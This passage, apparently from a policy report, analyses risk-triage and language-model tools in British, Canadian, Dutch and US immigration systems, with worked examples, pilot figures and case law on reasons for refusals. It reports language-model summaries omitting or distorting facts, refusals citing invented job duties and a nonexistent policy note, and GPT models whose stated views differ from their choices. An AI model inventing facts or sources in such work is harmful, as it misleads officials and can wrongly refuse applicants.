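The first replacement did not use nationality. Staff checked for recent travel to Britain or Ireland or residence in Europe, a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's income, two years of employment, and a planned stay of under a month. Applications that met at least three of these conditions went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior officer as "complex".

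The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort applications in October 2021, with a list that a minister had approved. A month later, it introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), another Access database, which it was still using for visitor visas in 2025. It has since written similar routing rules for other visas. The Home Office's *CARS(S) Guidance* allows closer scrutiny of student applications based on nationality where a minister has authorised it, and UK Visas and Immigration's *Complexity application routing solution (family)* (2025) covers marriage and family visas.

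"Complex" is a better label than "red" because it signals the need for care without implying what the officer should conclude. It still has consequences for the applicant. Neal looked at all 6,280 applications with usable data received worldwide on 1 November 2022. Officers decided 92% of the non-complex ones within the published standard of 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. When a junior officer passed a file up to a senior colleague, the figure fell to 30%. In its equality assessments, the Home Office had predicted only a "minimal" effect on service.

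Neal also examined the 41 risk profiles, involving 21 nationalities, that were used to send applications to senior officers. None relied on nationality alone, but some came close. One covered everyone of one nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of earlier applicants who fitted the profile had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile didn't specify any checks, and inspectors struggled to see how it would reduce the risk. The Home Office replied that review by a more senior officer was itself extra scrutiny.

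Some errors were more mundane. CARS searched forms for place names, so an unusual spelling could change whether someone matched a profile. Staff also typed in some details by hand, with targets of 50 to 70 applications a day. One told inspectors that they were "just looking for trigger words". In a sample of 100 cases, Neal found only one that CARS had routed wrongly and three that officers should have re-routed later. One officer still had "no faith" in the output because of data entry mistakes.

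It is hard to say whether the routing affects decisions. Neal found no sign of influence in 81 of the 100 cases. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took account of the routing, but officers said this was standard wording. This method can detect influence only if it shows up in the notes. An officer who reads a "complex" file more suspiciously probably won't write that down, and may not be aware of doing it.

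The Dutch foreign ministry ran a comparable system. In April 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had been profiling short-stay visa applicants since 2015, using variables that included nationality, age and sex. Applicants with high scores were sent to a slower, more intensive track. In 2022, the ministry's data protection officer had urged it to stop because of the risk of discrimination. A system like this cannot qualify for the EU AI Act's exception for preparatory tasks, because it profiles people.

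### A feedback loop in numbers

JCWI called the British tool's bias "self-amplifying". According to EIN, a high risk rating for a nationality would lead to more refusals, which would then raise the rating. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when the applicants do not differ.

Suppose two nationalities each send 1,000 applications, and 10% of each group merit refusal. Strict review of the first group catches 90% of the applications that merit refusal and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Light review of the second group catches 50% and wrongly refuses 1%.

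| Per 1,000 applications | Strict review | Light review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals | 45 | 9 |
| All refusals | 135 (13.5%) | 59 (5.9%) |
| Wrong approvals | 10 | 50 |

A score trained on these refusals would rate the first nationality 2.3 times as risky as the second. The department would then seem to have good evidence for continuing the strict review, and next year's figures would appear to confirm it. But honest applicants from the first country would be five times as likely to be wrongly refused as those from the second.

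The gap in this example stays at 13.5% against 5.9% for as long as the department keeps the same arrangement, so "self-amplifying" isn't quite the right description. The gap does grow if the score also changes what officers expect. If they start to wrongly refuse 10% of the first nationality's sound applications, that nationality's refusal rate rises to 18%, three times the other's.

The gap in refusal rates between nationalities also depends on how the department allocates its strict reviews. Suppose it begins, by accident, with 60% of one nationality's files under strict review and 40% of the other's. The refusal rates are then 10.5% and 8.9%. If the department divides next year's strict reviews in proportion to those rates, the split moves to 54% and 46%, and the gap shrinks. But if it strictly reviews all applications from the nationality with the higher refusal rate and none from the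 other, as a list of suspect nationalities does, the gap grows to its maximum in one step.

Correcting the data would only partly help. Even if appeals reversed every wrong refusal, 90 correct refusals would remain for the first nationality and 50 for the second, so the first would still look 1.8 times as risky. Data on what people do after they arrive would instead make the second look riskier. Of the 865 people given visas from the first country, 10 should have been refused, compared with 50 of the 941 from the second. If those people go on to break the rules, the second country will look more than four times as risky as the first. The department would discover that the two groups are equally risky only if it reviewed a sample of both in the same way.

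It is uncertain how far the British tools worked like this. Bolt listed approval rates and earlier refusals among the "building blocks" of the streaming method, but the published evidence doesn't show how much weight they had. According to Neal, the current list of nationalities is based partly on how often officers refuse their applications for deception and partly on asylum claims. Refusals for deception are a narrower and better measure than refusals in general, but officers find forged documents mostly where they look for them. In one week at Croydon, checks on files that CARS had picked out found 80 to 100 forgeries. Such checks benefit the department, but they produce new data only about applicants it already suspected.

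Better data is hard to get. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, the Home Office can't estimate how many people overstay their visas, which weakens its ability to target checks. Between January 2024 and June 2025, it also got no response to 36,263 requests to verify documents for visitor visas. Refusals are plentiful, with 553,632 for visitor visas in the year to June 2025, so anyone building a risk score will be tempted to use them.

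### Canada's approve-only models

Canada has tried to avoid the worst of these problems by building models that can approve applications but never refuse them. IRCC started with visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated those two models and added a third for all other countries. It also introduced similar tools in 2021 for spouses and partners in Canada, and in 2022 for visitors extending their stay.

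The design makes the model's mistakes less harmful. If the model fails to recognise a good application, an officer reads the file, as one would have under the old system. By contrast, a tool that wrongly flags an application leaves the applicant worse off than if there were no tool.

If the model did not approve a file, that is weak evidence that the application merits refusal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications merit refusal, and the model approves 400, including 4 of those 100. The 600 files left for officers then contain 96 that merit refusal, or 16% instead of 10%. An officer who knows how the system works can reasonably infer that a leftover file is somewhat more likely than the average application to merit refusal. But officers should still approve 84% of these files, and the lack of approval doesn't show what is wrong with a particular application.

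IRCC says it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. That is worth teaching, but it addresses only the most obvious form of the mistake. Officers who no longer see the easy files will get used to a queue with a higher share of weak applications, and their idea of a normal applicant may shift without their noticing. IRCC's briefing doesn't report any test of whether the training works. The department could test it by adding unmarked files that the model would have approved to officers' queues and counting how many they refuse. Experiments on how far officers rely on machine output would also help.

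Approve-only models can also lead to unequal refusals. Suppose two countries each have 900 sound applications, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of the sound applications they see. If the model approves half of those from the first country and none from the second, about 22 people from the first country and 45 from the second are wrongly refused. The model itself refuses no one, but it leaves officers twice as many sound applications to review from the second country. A model that learned from past approvals could easily produce this result if officers used to be harsher on the second country.

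IRCC says it reviews its rules for bias and has published more algorithmic impact assessments than any other federal body. For its International Experience Canada tool, which handles applications to a scheme for young people who want to work in Canada, it also published a peer review and an assessment of effects on different groups. These documents are more useful to an auditor than the promise that its tools never refuse applications, because they can show which applicants don't get automatic approval.

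#### The fraud-pattern tool

By contrast, IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool (ITAT), launched in 2023, uses patterns in confirmed cases of misuse to help choose applications for further checks.

Confirmed misuse is much better data to learn from than refusals. In the two-nationality example, using it would remove the 45 and 9 wrong refusals but leave the 90 and 50 correct ones, so a group that had received more checks in the past would still look worse. Keeping ITAT's output from the officers who decide the cases doesn't fix this, because extra verification will find more fraud in the groups it targets whatever the officers know. IRCC would also need to verify some randomly chosen applications and compare the results.

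### Screening in the United States

Less is public about American screening tools. Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation?*, quotes the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory on Asylum Text Analytics, which USCIS uses. The tool looks for copied claims by scanning the written accounts in asylum applications for common language patterns. The entry, as Browning quotes it, gives the tool's purpose and method but no error rate.

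Copied text is sometimes a sign of fraud, but it can also mean that two applicants used the same interpreter or the same charity's template, or fled the same attack. Browning expects the tool to particularly disadvantage people with limited English, who depend most on others to write their accounts. A match is a good reason to compare two files, but an officer should find out why the texts are alike before disbelieving either applicant.

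Browning also describes a USCIS tool called Predicted to Naturalize, which makes recommendations on citizenship applications. If that description is right, the tool does more than triage, and the agency would have to consider whether its output is a "principal basis" for decisions under the OMB memorandum.

The State Department has screened people who already have visas. In March 2025, according to Browning, its "Catch and Revoke" effort set out to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders with the help of AI, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. A search for something rare produces mostly false alarms, even when the tool is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 50,000 accounts really do contain such support. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 45 people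 correctly and about 500 wrongly, so an officer who assumed each flag was probably right would be mistaken more than nine times out of ten.

### An experiment with language models

Most of these tools are databases, rules or older machine learning. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) studied how language models might choose between applicants. They adapted an earlier experiment in which Americans acted as immigration officials and chose between two imaginary immigrants. They gave 10,000 randomly generated pairs to two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. Each profile listed nine attributes, such as sex, country of origin, education, profession and earlier trips to the United States. The model had to choose the better case for admission in a one-word answer.

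Mao and Zhao then estimated a weight, β, for each attribute. If two applicants differ only in that attribute, the chance of choosing the one who has it is 1/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>), so a weight of zero means an even chance. The table converts some of these weights into choices out of 100.

| Choice between otherwise identical applicants | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a US job contract, over plans to look for work | 65 | 91 | 99 |
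| Doctor, over janitor | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| Woman, over man | 53 | 58 | 63 |
| Iraqi, over Indian | 35 | 48 | 59 |

The models mostly shared people's preferences about work but held them much more strongly. Part of this difference is probably due to consistency. People disagree with one another, which pulls their average towards 50, while a single model tends to give similar answers every time. That consistency is a disadvantage for applicants, because a janitor who is unlucky with one officer might be lucky with the next but has no such second chance with a single model.

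On nationality, the models' choices didn't match their interview answers. In Mao and Zhao's interviews, GPT-4's answers suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks. In the experiment, it chose Iraqi and Sudanese applicants over otherwise identical Indian ones more than half the time. GPT-3.5 answered that sex should not influence immigration decisions, yet its choices favoured women. A department that wants to know how a model treats different groups should therefore test its choices rather than rely on its answers.

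Mao and Zhao conclude that language models have significant potential to support immigration decisions, partly because they reason like people. Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The people in the comparison were expressing preferences, with no immigration law to apply. A visa officer has to decide whether one person meets the conditions, on evidence that the profiles didn't contain, rather than which of two strangers would be more useful. The two models are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A department could still use the method by taking real files, changing only the nationality or the sex, and checking whether a newer model sorts them differently.

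### Conditions for a triage tool

The most important condition is that the department review a random sample of files from every stream. Each file should get the same thorough review, from officers who don't know how the tool sorted it. Without this sample, the department can't know whether a high-risk group is actually riskier or has just had more checks. With 1,000 files from each of two nationalities, it could estimate the difference between their refusal rates to within about three percentage points, and use the same data in formal tests for unequal treatment. Reviewing a few thousand files thoroughly would add little work for a department that handles millions.

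The other conditions follow from the cases above:

- The department should not train or adjust a score on refusals alone. Verified fraud is better, provided that some of the verification is random.
- The tool should find more verified problems than a random selection of the same size. If it doesn't, there is no justification for the extra delay.
- Officers should get a specific task, such as confirming a bank statement with the bank, and no general rating. Where someone else can do the check, the deciding officer needs only the result.
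- Disagreeing with the tool should take no more effort than agreeing with it. Managers should check a share of both kinds of decision.
- Any use of nationality, or of close substitutes such as birthplace, needs a clear legal basis, current evidence and an expiry date. When Neal inspected CARS, 13 risk profiles had passed their review dates, and the average delay was almost 11 months. A profile that nobody has reviewed should switch itself off.
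- Every stream should have a maximum waiting time, and the department should publish how long each one actually takes.

Departments will object to publishing more than that because applicants could learn to game the system. When the inspection report came out in 2020, Bolt accepted that "unscrupulous parties" could exploit greater transparency, according to ICIBI, but still called for the Home Office to be more open. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of information a tool uses, along with refusal rates and waiting times by nationality, and to keep the exact thresholds and current fraud patterns secret. An independent auditor should have access to both the published and the secret information.

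## Checking summaries, policy searches and drafted text against the file

After triage, the officer handling a file may rely on a language model's summary, policy search or draft letter. These outputs are easier to check than a risk score because someone can compare each statement with its source documents, but no single comparison reveals every kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose an asylum claimant says in her interview that the police came to her house on 3 May while she was away, and that her brother told her about it. She adds that she had reported threats to the same police in March and nobody helped her. The table shows errors that could appear in a summary of her account, or in a refusal that relies on it.

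| Error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about her report in March | List the important facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the summary |
| Distortion | "Police confronted the claimant at home on 3 May" | Read the passage that the statement comes from |
| Invented fact | "Police showed the claimant an arrest warrant" | Look for any passage that supports the statement |
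| Invented source | A policy note that the government never published | Look for the note in the official list |

An officer who traces every sentence of the summary back to the transcript will find the distortion and the arrest warrant but not the missing report, because the summary has no sentence about it to trace. Similarly, looking up a policy note shows that the note exists but not that it supports the officer's claim.

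Either the distortion or the omission could lead the officer to refuse the claim. If the claimant said elsewhere that she spent 3 May with an aunt, the distorted sentence contradicts her account, and the officer may conclude she is lying. The missing report matters because an asylum claim depends partly on whether the authorities in her home country would protect her.

### Britain's two pilots

The most detailed evidence on these errors comes from the Home Office's 2024 tests of its two asylum tools, each carried out in two asylum offices chosen because they were available. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat assistant that finds and summarises country policy notes and the department's responses to requests for country information.

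| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

ACS cut the time officers spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. With APS, officers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The officers recorded these savings themselves.

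Technical specialists read every ACS summary before an officer could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and officers handled those cases in the usual way. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* described the removals as "serious errors", while the Home Office called them a small proportion. The evaluation doesn't separate omissions from inaccuracies, so we can't tell which was the bigger problem.

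Because of the removals, officers in the pilot worked only with summaries that a specialist had approved, so their results can't show what happens when an officer receives a bad one. The 23 minutes include only the officers' time, not the specialists'. If long or confusing interviews were more likely to produce bad summaries, removing those cases would also have left the test group with easier ones and made the tool look faster than it was.

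The Home Office judged the quality of decisions by a dip-sample, a review of a selection of finished cases. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions with and without ACS, and none of the problems they recorded involved the tool. The result for APS was similar. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 95 comparison cases, even a review of every case could have missed a change of several percentage points.

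The department's scoring system is also lenient. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a blog post about asylum decisions by thoughtsonimmigration, describes its five grades. The third covers decisions with a "significant error", which can include serious omissions, but the department still counts them as correct. Even the fourth, for decisions with errors serious enough to fail a check, counts as "probably correct". If the pilot's reviewers used the same cut-off, a summary could have made a decision noticeably worse without changing the result. A reviewer who read only the decision would also miss any fact that both the summary and the decision left out.

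Officers had mixed views of ACS. Only 26 of the 60 in the first phase answered the survey the Home Office used. About 20 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in it. Open Rights Group presents that last figure as 23% of caseworkers, which makes a count of six people seem more reliable than it is.

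Some officers said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Their absence made the tool slower to use and the summaries harder to check.

APS did give references, and users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79% were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately. But officers can be confident in a wrong answer, so specialists would have to compare a sample of answers with the notes to measure accuracy. The evaluation reports no figure from such a comparison.

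### Checks after the rollouts

All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool APS in July 2025 and the summary tool ACS in April 2026. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 live ACS summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22% of those checked, according to the department's answers to freedom of information requests, cited in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

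Those figures do not account for 19 summaries. Most likely, the specialists neither passed nor failed them. Illingworth says that summaries go to a second review if they fail or if someone flags them, and that 30 of the 56 given a second review failed it. If the 19 were flagged, 64 summaries needed a second review and eight had not yet had one. This fits the numbers but is only a guess. The first-stage failure rate would be 22% if the 19 eventually passed, 24% if they are left out, and 32% if they all failed.

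The 30 failures at the second review are 15% of the original sample. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaign group's conclusion that both 22% and 15% are significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot. The arithmetic is right, but the figures measure different things.

In the pilot, specialists looked for inaccurate or incomplete summaries. The live checks use a form with five criteria, and a summary can fail on only two of them. It fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for "consistency", meaning factual agreement with the interview. A third criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for a low relevance score.

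An accurate summary that omits an important fact could therefore have counted towards the 9% but not the 22%. An accurate and complete summary that was too muddled to be useful could have counted towards the 22% but not necessarily the 9%. The interviews also differed, and the specialists may have been stricter in one exercise than in the other. The rates show that Home Office specialists keep finding unacceptable summaries, and by a standard that doesn't directly count omissions, but they don't show that the tool got worse.

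The handling of bad summaries has also changed. In the pilot, a specialist removed them before officers saw them, but most summaries now go to officers without that check. In April 2026, an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister then responsible replied in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that a human was involved and that nobody could use the tool to decide a claim, which implies that officers are expected to catch the errors.

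Officers can email a dedicated inbox about a bad summary, but it received only seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. The specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked. Some officers may have corrected mistakes without telling anyone, but a department can't treat the small number of reports as evidence that the summaries are good.

The Home Office says its tools only help caseworkers "in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. That is a sensible use, but caseworkers need references to find their way around the records. If the live version of ACS still lacks them, an officer who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source. The department told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly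 and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate, which is considering what to inspect next year, said it had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied.

#### Policy search

There is even less information about how well APS works now. The Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer given before the ACS rollout, said that specialists were still testing APS and that the department logs every question officers ask it. A minister confirmed that the testing had stopped by August 2026, and EIN reports that APS has no ongoing quality control comparable to the ACS checks.

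Stopping was a mistake, because an APS error can spread further than an ACS error. A bad interview summary affects one claimant, but a wrong answer about whether women can get police protection in a particular country could affect every woman from that country whose caseworker asks the same question. APS answers can also become outdated when the department revises a policy note, even if nobody changes the tool.

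A policy note is already a summary of reports by governments, charities and journalists, so APS produces summaries of summaries, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out. Qualifications are easily lost in the process. A report might describe police protection as available in the capital but unreliable elsewhere, the policy note might call it "generally available", and the tool's answer might drop "generally". The Home Office designed APS so that officers have to open the full note, but this protects claimants only if officers read the relevant passage rather than just copy the note's title.

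The department's overall figures don't show the promised gain in speed either. EIN reports that Open Rights Group found average monthly initial decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier, while the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Staffing, policy changes or a different mix of cases could explain this, so it isn't evidence that the tools slow officers down. But the minutes officers logged in a small pilot aren't good evidence that decisions are faster nationally.

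### The Adé refusal in Canada

The British figures are about summaries that officers read. In Canada, false information appeared in a refusal letter itself.

Kémy Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University. According to Powell, she was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence. Powell describes her as French, but Peoples Gazette (2026) describes her as Nigerian. IRCC refused her application in February 2026 because her job duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she had claimed.

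The duties in the letter were not hers. Peoples Gazette reported that they included wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. IRCC also stated in the letter that an officer had verified the generated content.

It isn't clear how those duties got into the letter. A language model may have invented them. But they are detailed and fit together like the duties of a real job in industrial electronics, so they might instead have come from another applicant's file or a standard occupation description. If the model invented them, the department needs to check drafts against the file. If they came from someone else's file, the department also has a privacy breach and probably a second case to correct.

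The letter is also hard to reconcile with IRCC's ban on using generative AI to support decisions on applications. The false duties were the ground for the refusal, and an officer who had compared Adé's real duties with the job she claimed would have had no reason to write about robot panels. The department would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the officer had already decided and used the model only to write the letter.

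This case shows that a statement of verification means little unless the department records what the officer checked. Nothing in a postdoctoral researcher's job resembles wiring control circuits, and a comparison with a letter from her employer would have exposed the problem in a minute or two, so either nobody made that comparison or somebody made it very carelessly. The case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

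### The missing policy note on Morocco

In July 2026, a British tribunal judge dealt with a refusal that relied on a source nobody could find. The claimant was a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child. She said she had been forced to marry as a child and had suffered rape and years of domestic abuse. She also said her husband, a powerful convicted criminal, might kill her if she returned.

The Home Office refused a woman's claim based on what it described as a July 2021 country policy note, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*. Officials wrote in the refusal letter that the note showed Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her circumstances. The judge found that the note appeared never to have existed, and questioned whether the Home Office had used AI.

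The judge's suspicion is reasonable, since language models can invent sources, but it isn't proof. An officer could have copied a paragraph from a refusal about another country and changed the name, or given a real document the wrong title and date. Even if the officer used AI, it might have been a public chatbot rather than APS.

The Home Office logs every question put to APS, so it can check whether the officer asked about Morocco. If the logs include the answers, it can also check whether the tool produced the false reference. Document histories and network records might show whether the officer used another chatbot. The department's general position is that its AI tools don't decide claims and that officers can't use them in isolation. Whatever produced the reference, an officer sent out a refusal without opening the document it relied on.

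A similar problem has reached Canada's Federal Court. An adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation when removing a man's refugee status, and the judge said the error undermined the decision (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). A false source can weaken a decision even if nobody proves that AI produced it.

Counts of such cases need the same caution. By late October 2026, a British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had reached 100 cases, but it includes both suspected and confirmed uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The total doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI or how many false references went unnoticed.

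British immigration judges already expect lawyers to check their sources. After a barrister cited a Court of Appeal judgment that ChatGPT had invented, the Upper Tribunal referred him to his regulator and told lawyers to check citations and quotations against reputable sources, according to EIN's *Immigration tribunal warns on AI misuse*. The tribunal dealt with AI hallucinations again, along with the supervision of legal staff, in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for the anonymous claimant. It would be odd to hold the department to a lower standard, since it wrote the policy notes and has the complete list of them.

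### Would a newer model fix this?

Open Rights Group says both British tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. WIRED reports that they run on GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to Illingworth, no published government document names either model. Language models have improved a great deal since both were released, and one current in late 2026 would probably distort and invent less. The 22% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how a tool bought today would perform.

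There is no public test of newer models on asylum interviews, though, and results from other tasks only help a little. The UK government evaluated Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme, on 87,738 responses, with 125 people reviewing its work. Agreement between the tool and a single reviewer scored 0.816 out of 1, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left the tool's choices unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. Reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which may explain some of the difference.

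Assigning a theme to a short response is much easier than condensing a 50-page interview, so these scores don't carry over to ACS. But the test's design does, and it includes a human comparison, which neither ACS error rate has. Officers also forget things and write poor notes. If specialists marked officers' own notes on the same form, they might fail 5% of them or 30%, and the case for the tool would be much stronger at 30%.

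Specialists don't always agree about the summaries. If all 45 ACS failures were among the 56 summaries that had a second review, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of them. A department should therefore have two people mark each summary independently and report how often they disagree.

The Home Office could test a newer model by having it summarise the interviews behind the 203 summaries it has already checked. Specialists would then assess the old and new summaries without knowing which is which. The Home Office could also include officers' notes on some of the same interviews. This would separate the effect of the model from differences between cases and between specialists.

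A better model's output will still need checking. What the model includes in its summary of a long interview depends partly on its instructions, which the Home Office has refused to publish for ACS. Rarer errors can also be harder to catch, because an officer who has read 50 good summaries in a row has less reason to open the next transcript.

### A checking procedure

The department should first save the exact output the officer saw, along with the source documents, the instructions and the version of the model. It can't rely on running the tool again, because a later summary may not contain the error that misled the officer. Illingworth reconstructed the unpublished ACS instructions and ran them a hundred times to show how the output changes.

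#### Link every statement to a passage

Software can number each question and answer in a transcript and require the model to attach a number to every factual statement. The model can attach the wrong number, so it should also quote the few words that support the statement. The software can then check that those words appear at that place in the transcript, and should hold back any statement without a match.

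This finds most invented facts before an officer reads them, but it misses distortions, because a real quotation can accompany a false paraphrase. In the example, the words "the police came to the house" are in the transcript, but the claimant wasn't at the house at the time. For every statement that could affect the result, the officer has to read the passage and the questions before and after it.

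Links in a draft letter should lead to the original evidence, not to the summary. If the summary wrongly says that police confronted the claimant at home and the draft repeats it, checking the draft against the summary won't reveal the error. For an applicant like Adé, each job duty in the draft should link to the employer's letter or the application form. If a duty has no link, the officer should not be able to send the draft.

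The links also have to be quick to use. ACS saved 23 minutes per case in the pilot, so a half-hour check would more than cancel the saving. An officer can open ten linked passages in a few minutes, while finding the same ten in an unmarked 50-page transcript could take the full 23 minutes.

#### Confirm that sources exist and support the claim

The department should keep a list of the title, date and version of every policy note it has published. Software can compare each reference in a draft letter with the list and block the letter if there is no match. This check needs little computing, so it can run on every decision. It would have stopped the Moroccan refusal whether a language model or an officer had made up the reference.

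An officer then has to open the note and find the passage, because a real source can be out of date or contradict the claim. The draft should include the passage's paragraph number and any qualification attached to it. If the note says that protection is "generally" available, the officer also has to explain why it would be available to this claimant.

#### Search separately for omissions

A checker who knows asylum law has to read the transcript before seeing the summary and list the facts that could affect the claim, such as who threatened the claimant, why, whether she sought help, whether she could live safely elsewhere in the country, and how she explained any inconsistency. The checker then looks for each fact in the summary and, if one is missing, notes whether the omission would help or harm her.

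The results depend heavily on whether the department counts missing facts or incomplete summaries. Suppose specialists list 15 important facts in each interview and the tool omits 4% of them. If the omissions are spread randomly, about 46% of summaries will lack at least one important fact. A department should publish both figures. It should also fail any summary that omits a fact that could change the decision, which the current ACS form doesn't do.

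A full search takes at least as long as reading the transcript, which is more than an hour per case if the pilot's figures are typical. The department should do it in tests before deployment, after every change to the model or its instructions, and on a random sample of live cases. For proposed refusals, the deciding officer should do a shorter version by listing the main facts from the transcript before opening the summary. This should add little work if, as ministers say, caseworkers still read every document.

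A language model could search the remaining cases for omissions, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the summaries, which may overlook the same facts twice. The department can measure how well this works by taking 100 summaries that specialists have approved, deleting one important fact from each, and mixing them with 100 intact ones. If the checking model flags 80 of the altered summaries and 10 of the intact ones, it is useful for choosing which transcripts to read again. It would still miss one omission in five, so a summary it doesn't flag may be incomplete.

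## What the law requires a refusal to say

A refusal letter can match the applicant's file in every detail and still be unlawful if it doesn't explain how those facts led to the refusal. For example, an officer might correctly list an applicant's age, job and savings, then write only that they aren't satisfied she will go home. Neither the applicant nor a judge could tell from this letter what the problem was.

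### What reasons are for

The applicant needs to know what would have changed the outcome. If the officer doubted the source of a large deposit, she can apply again with the sale contract for her flat. If the officer misread the balance, she can ask the department to reconsider or go to court. If the refusal gives only "insufficient funds" as the reason, she can't tell which of these to do.

A judge needs to follow the officer's reasoning, including why the officer preferred one piece of evidence to another. In judicial review, the judge usually focuses on the officer's reasons.

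Having to write reasons also makes officers check their reasoning. An officer who tries to explain why a promised promotion at home gives an applicant no incentive to return may find that they can't, and grant the visa. This works only if the officer, not a drafting tool, explains the decision, and can still change it.

### How much detail each system requires

#### Canada

In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada set the test judges use to review official decisions. The registrar of citizenship had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The Court ruled in his favour and held that a reasonable decision shows justification, transparency and intelligibility. A reader must be able to see the official's reasoning, follow it and find that it "adds up", and the reasoning must fit the law and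 the evidence.

Reasons can meet this standard without being perfect. The person challenging a decision has to prove that it is unreasonable, and only a central or significant flaw counts. Judges don't normally reweigh the evidence. The Court also held that reasons must reflect what is at stake, so a refusal that could send someone back to danger needs a fuller explanation than one that prevents a holiday.

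In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a Federal Court judge repeated an earlier summary of what an officer's reasons must contain in study permit cases. Visa officers face a "deluge" of applications, so their reasons can be short, but they must set out the key steps in the analysis and respond to the applicant's main points. The refusal letter often gives only a standard ground, and the reasoning is in the officer's electronic notes.

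#### Britain

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but fairness can require them, as the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993). The home secretary had set the minimum time that prisoners with mandatory life sentences had to serve, without telling them why. The Lords ruled that the prisoners were entitled to reasons, partly because a prisoner who didn't know the reasons couldn't tell whether the home secretary had made a mistake that a court could correct. Under the immigration rules, a decision refusing asylum must state the reasons in fact and law, so asylum claimants don't need to rely on the fairness argument.

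*South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) provides the usual test of whether reasons are good enough. The council complained that a planning inspector hadn't properly explained the decision to let a Gypsy woman keep her mobile home on protected land. The House of Lords disagreed, and held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand the official's conclusions on the main disputed issues. The reasons can be brief and needn't cover every consideration, since the parties already know what the dispute is about. A challenger also has to show that the inadequate reasons caused them substantial prejudice.

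The assumption about what the parties know suits a planning dispute better than a visa refusal, because both sides in a planning appeal have seen each other's arguments. A visa applicant may never have heard the officer's concern, so she learns much less from a brief letter than a council would.

#### The Schengen countries

The EU's Visa Code, the law on Schengen short-stay visas, requires consulates to use a standard form for refusals. The form has a box for each ground, such as missing proof of funds or reasonable doubts about whether the applicant will leave, and a space for remarks.

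The EU's Court of Justice considered the limits of such a form in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (C-225/19 and C-226/19), decided in November 2020. An Egyptian man wanted to visit his wife's parents in the Netherlands, and a Syrian woman wanted to visit her children there. The Dutch authorities refused both because another member state had objected. The box they ticked covered threats to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations, and didn't show which one applied.

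The Court held that this was not enough. The Dutch authorities had to name the objecting state and the specific ground, and add the essence of its reasons where appropriate. They also had to tell applicants which authority in that state could explain how to challenge the objection. The Court relied on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because people need to know the reasons before they can decide whether to go to court. But it didn't require Dutch courts to review whether the objection was justified, which was a matter for the objecting state's courts.

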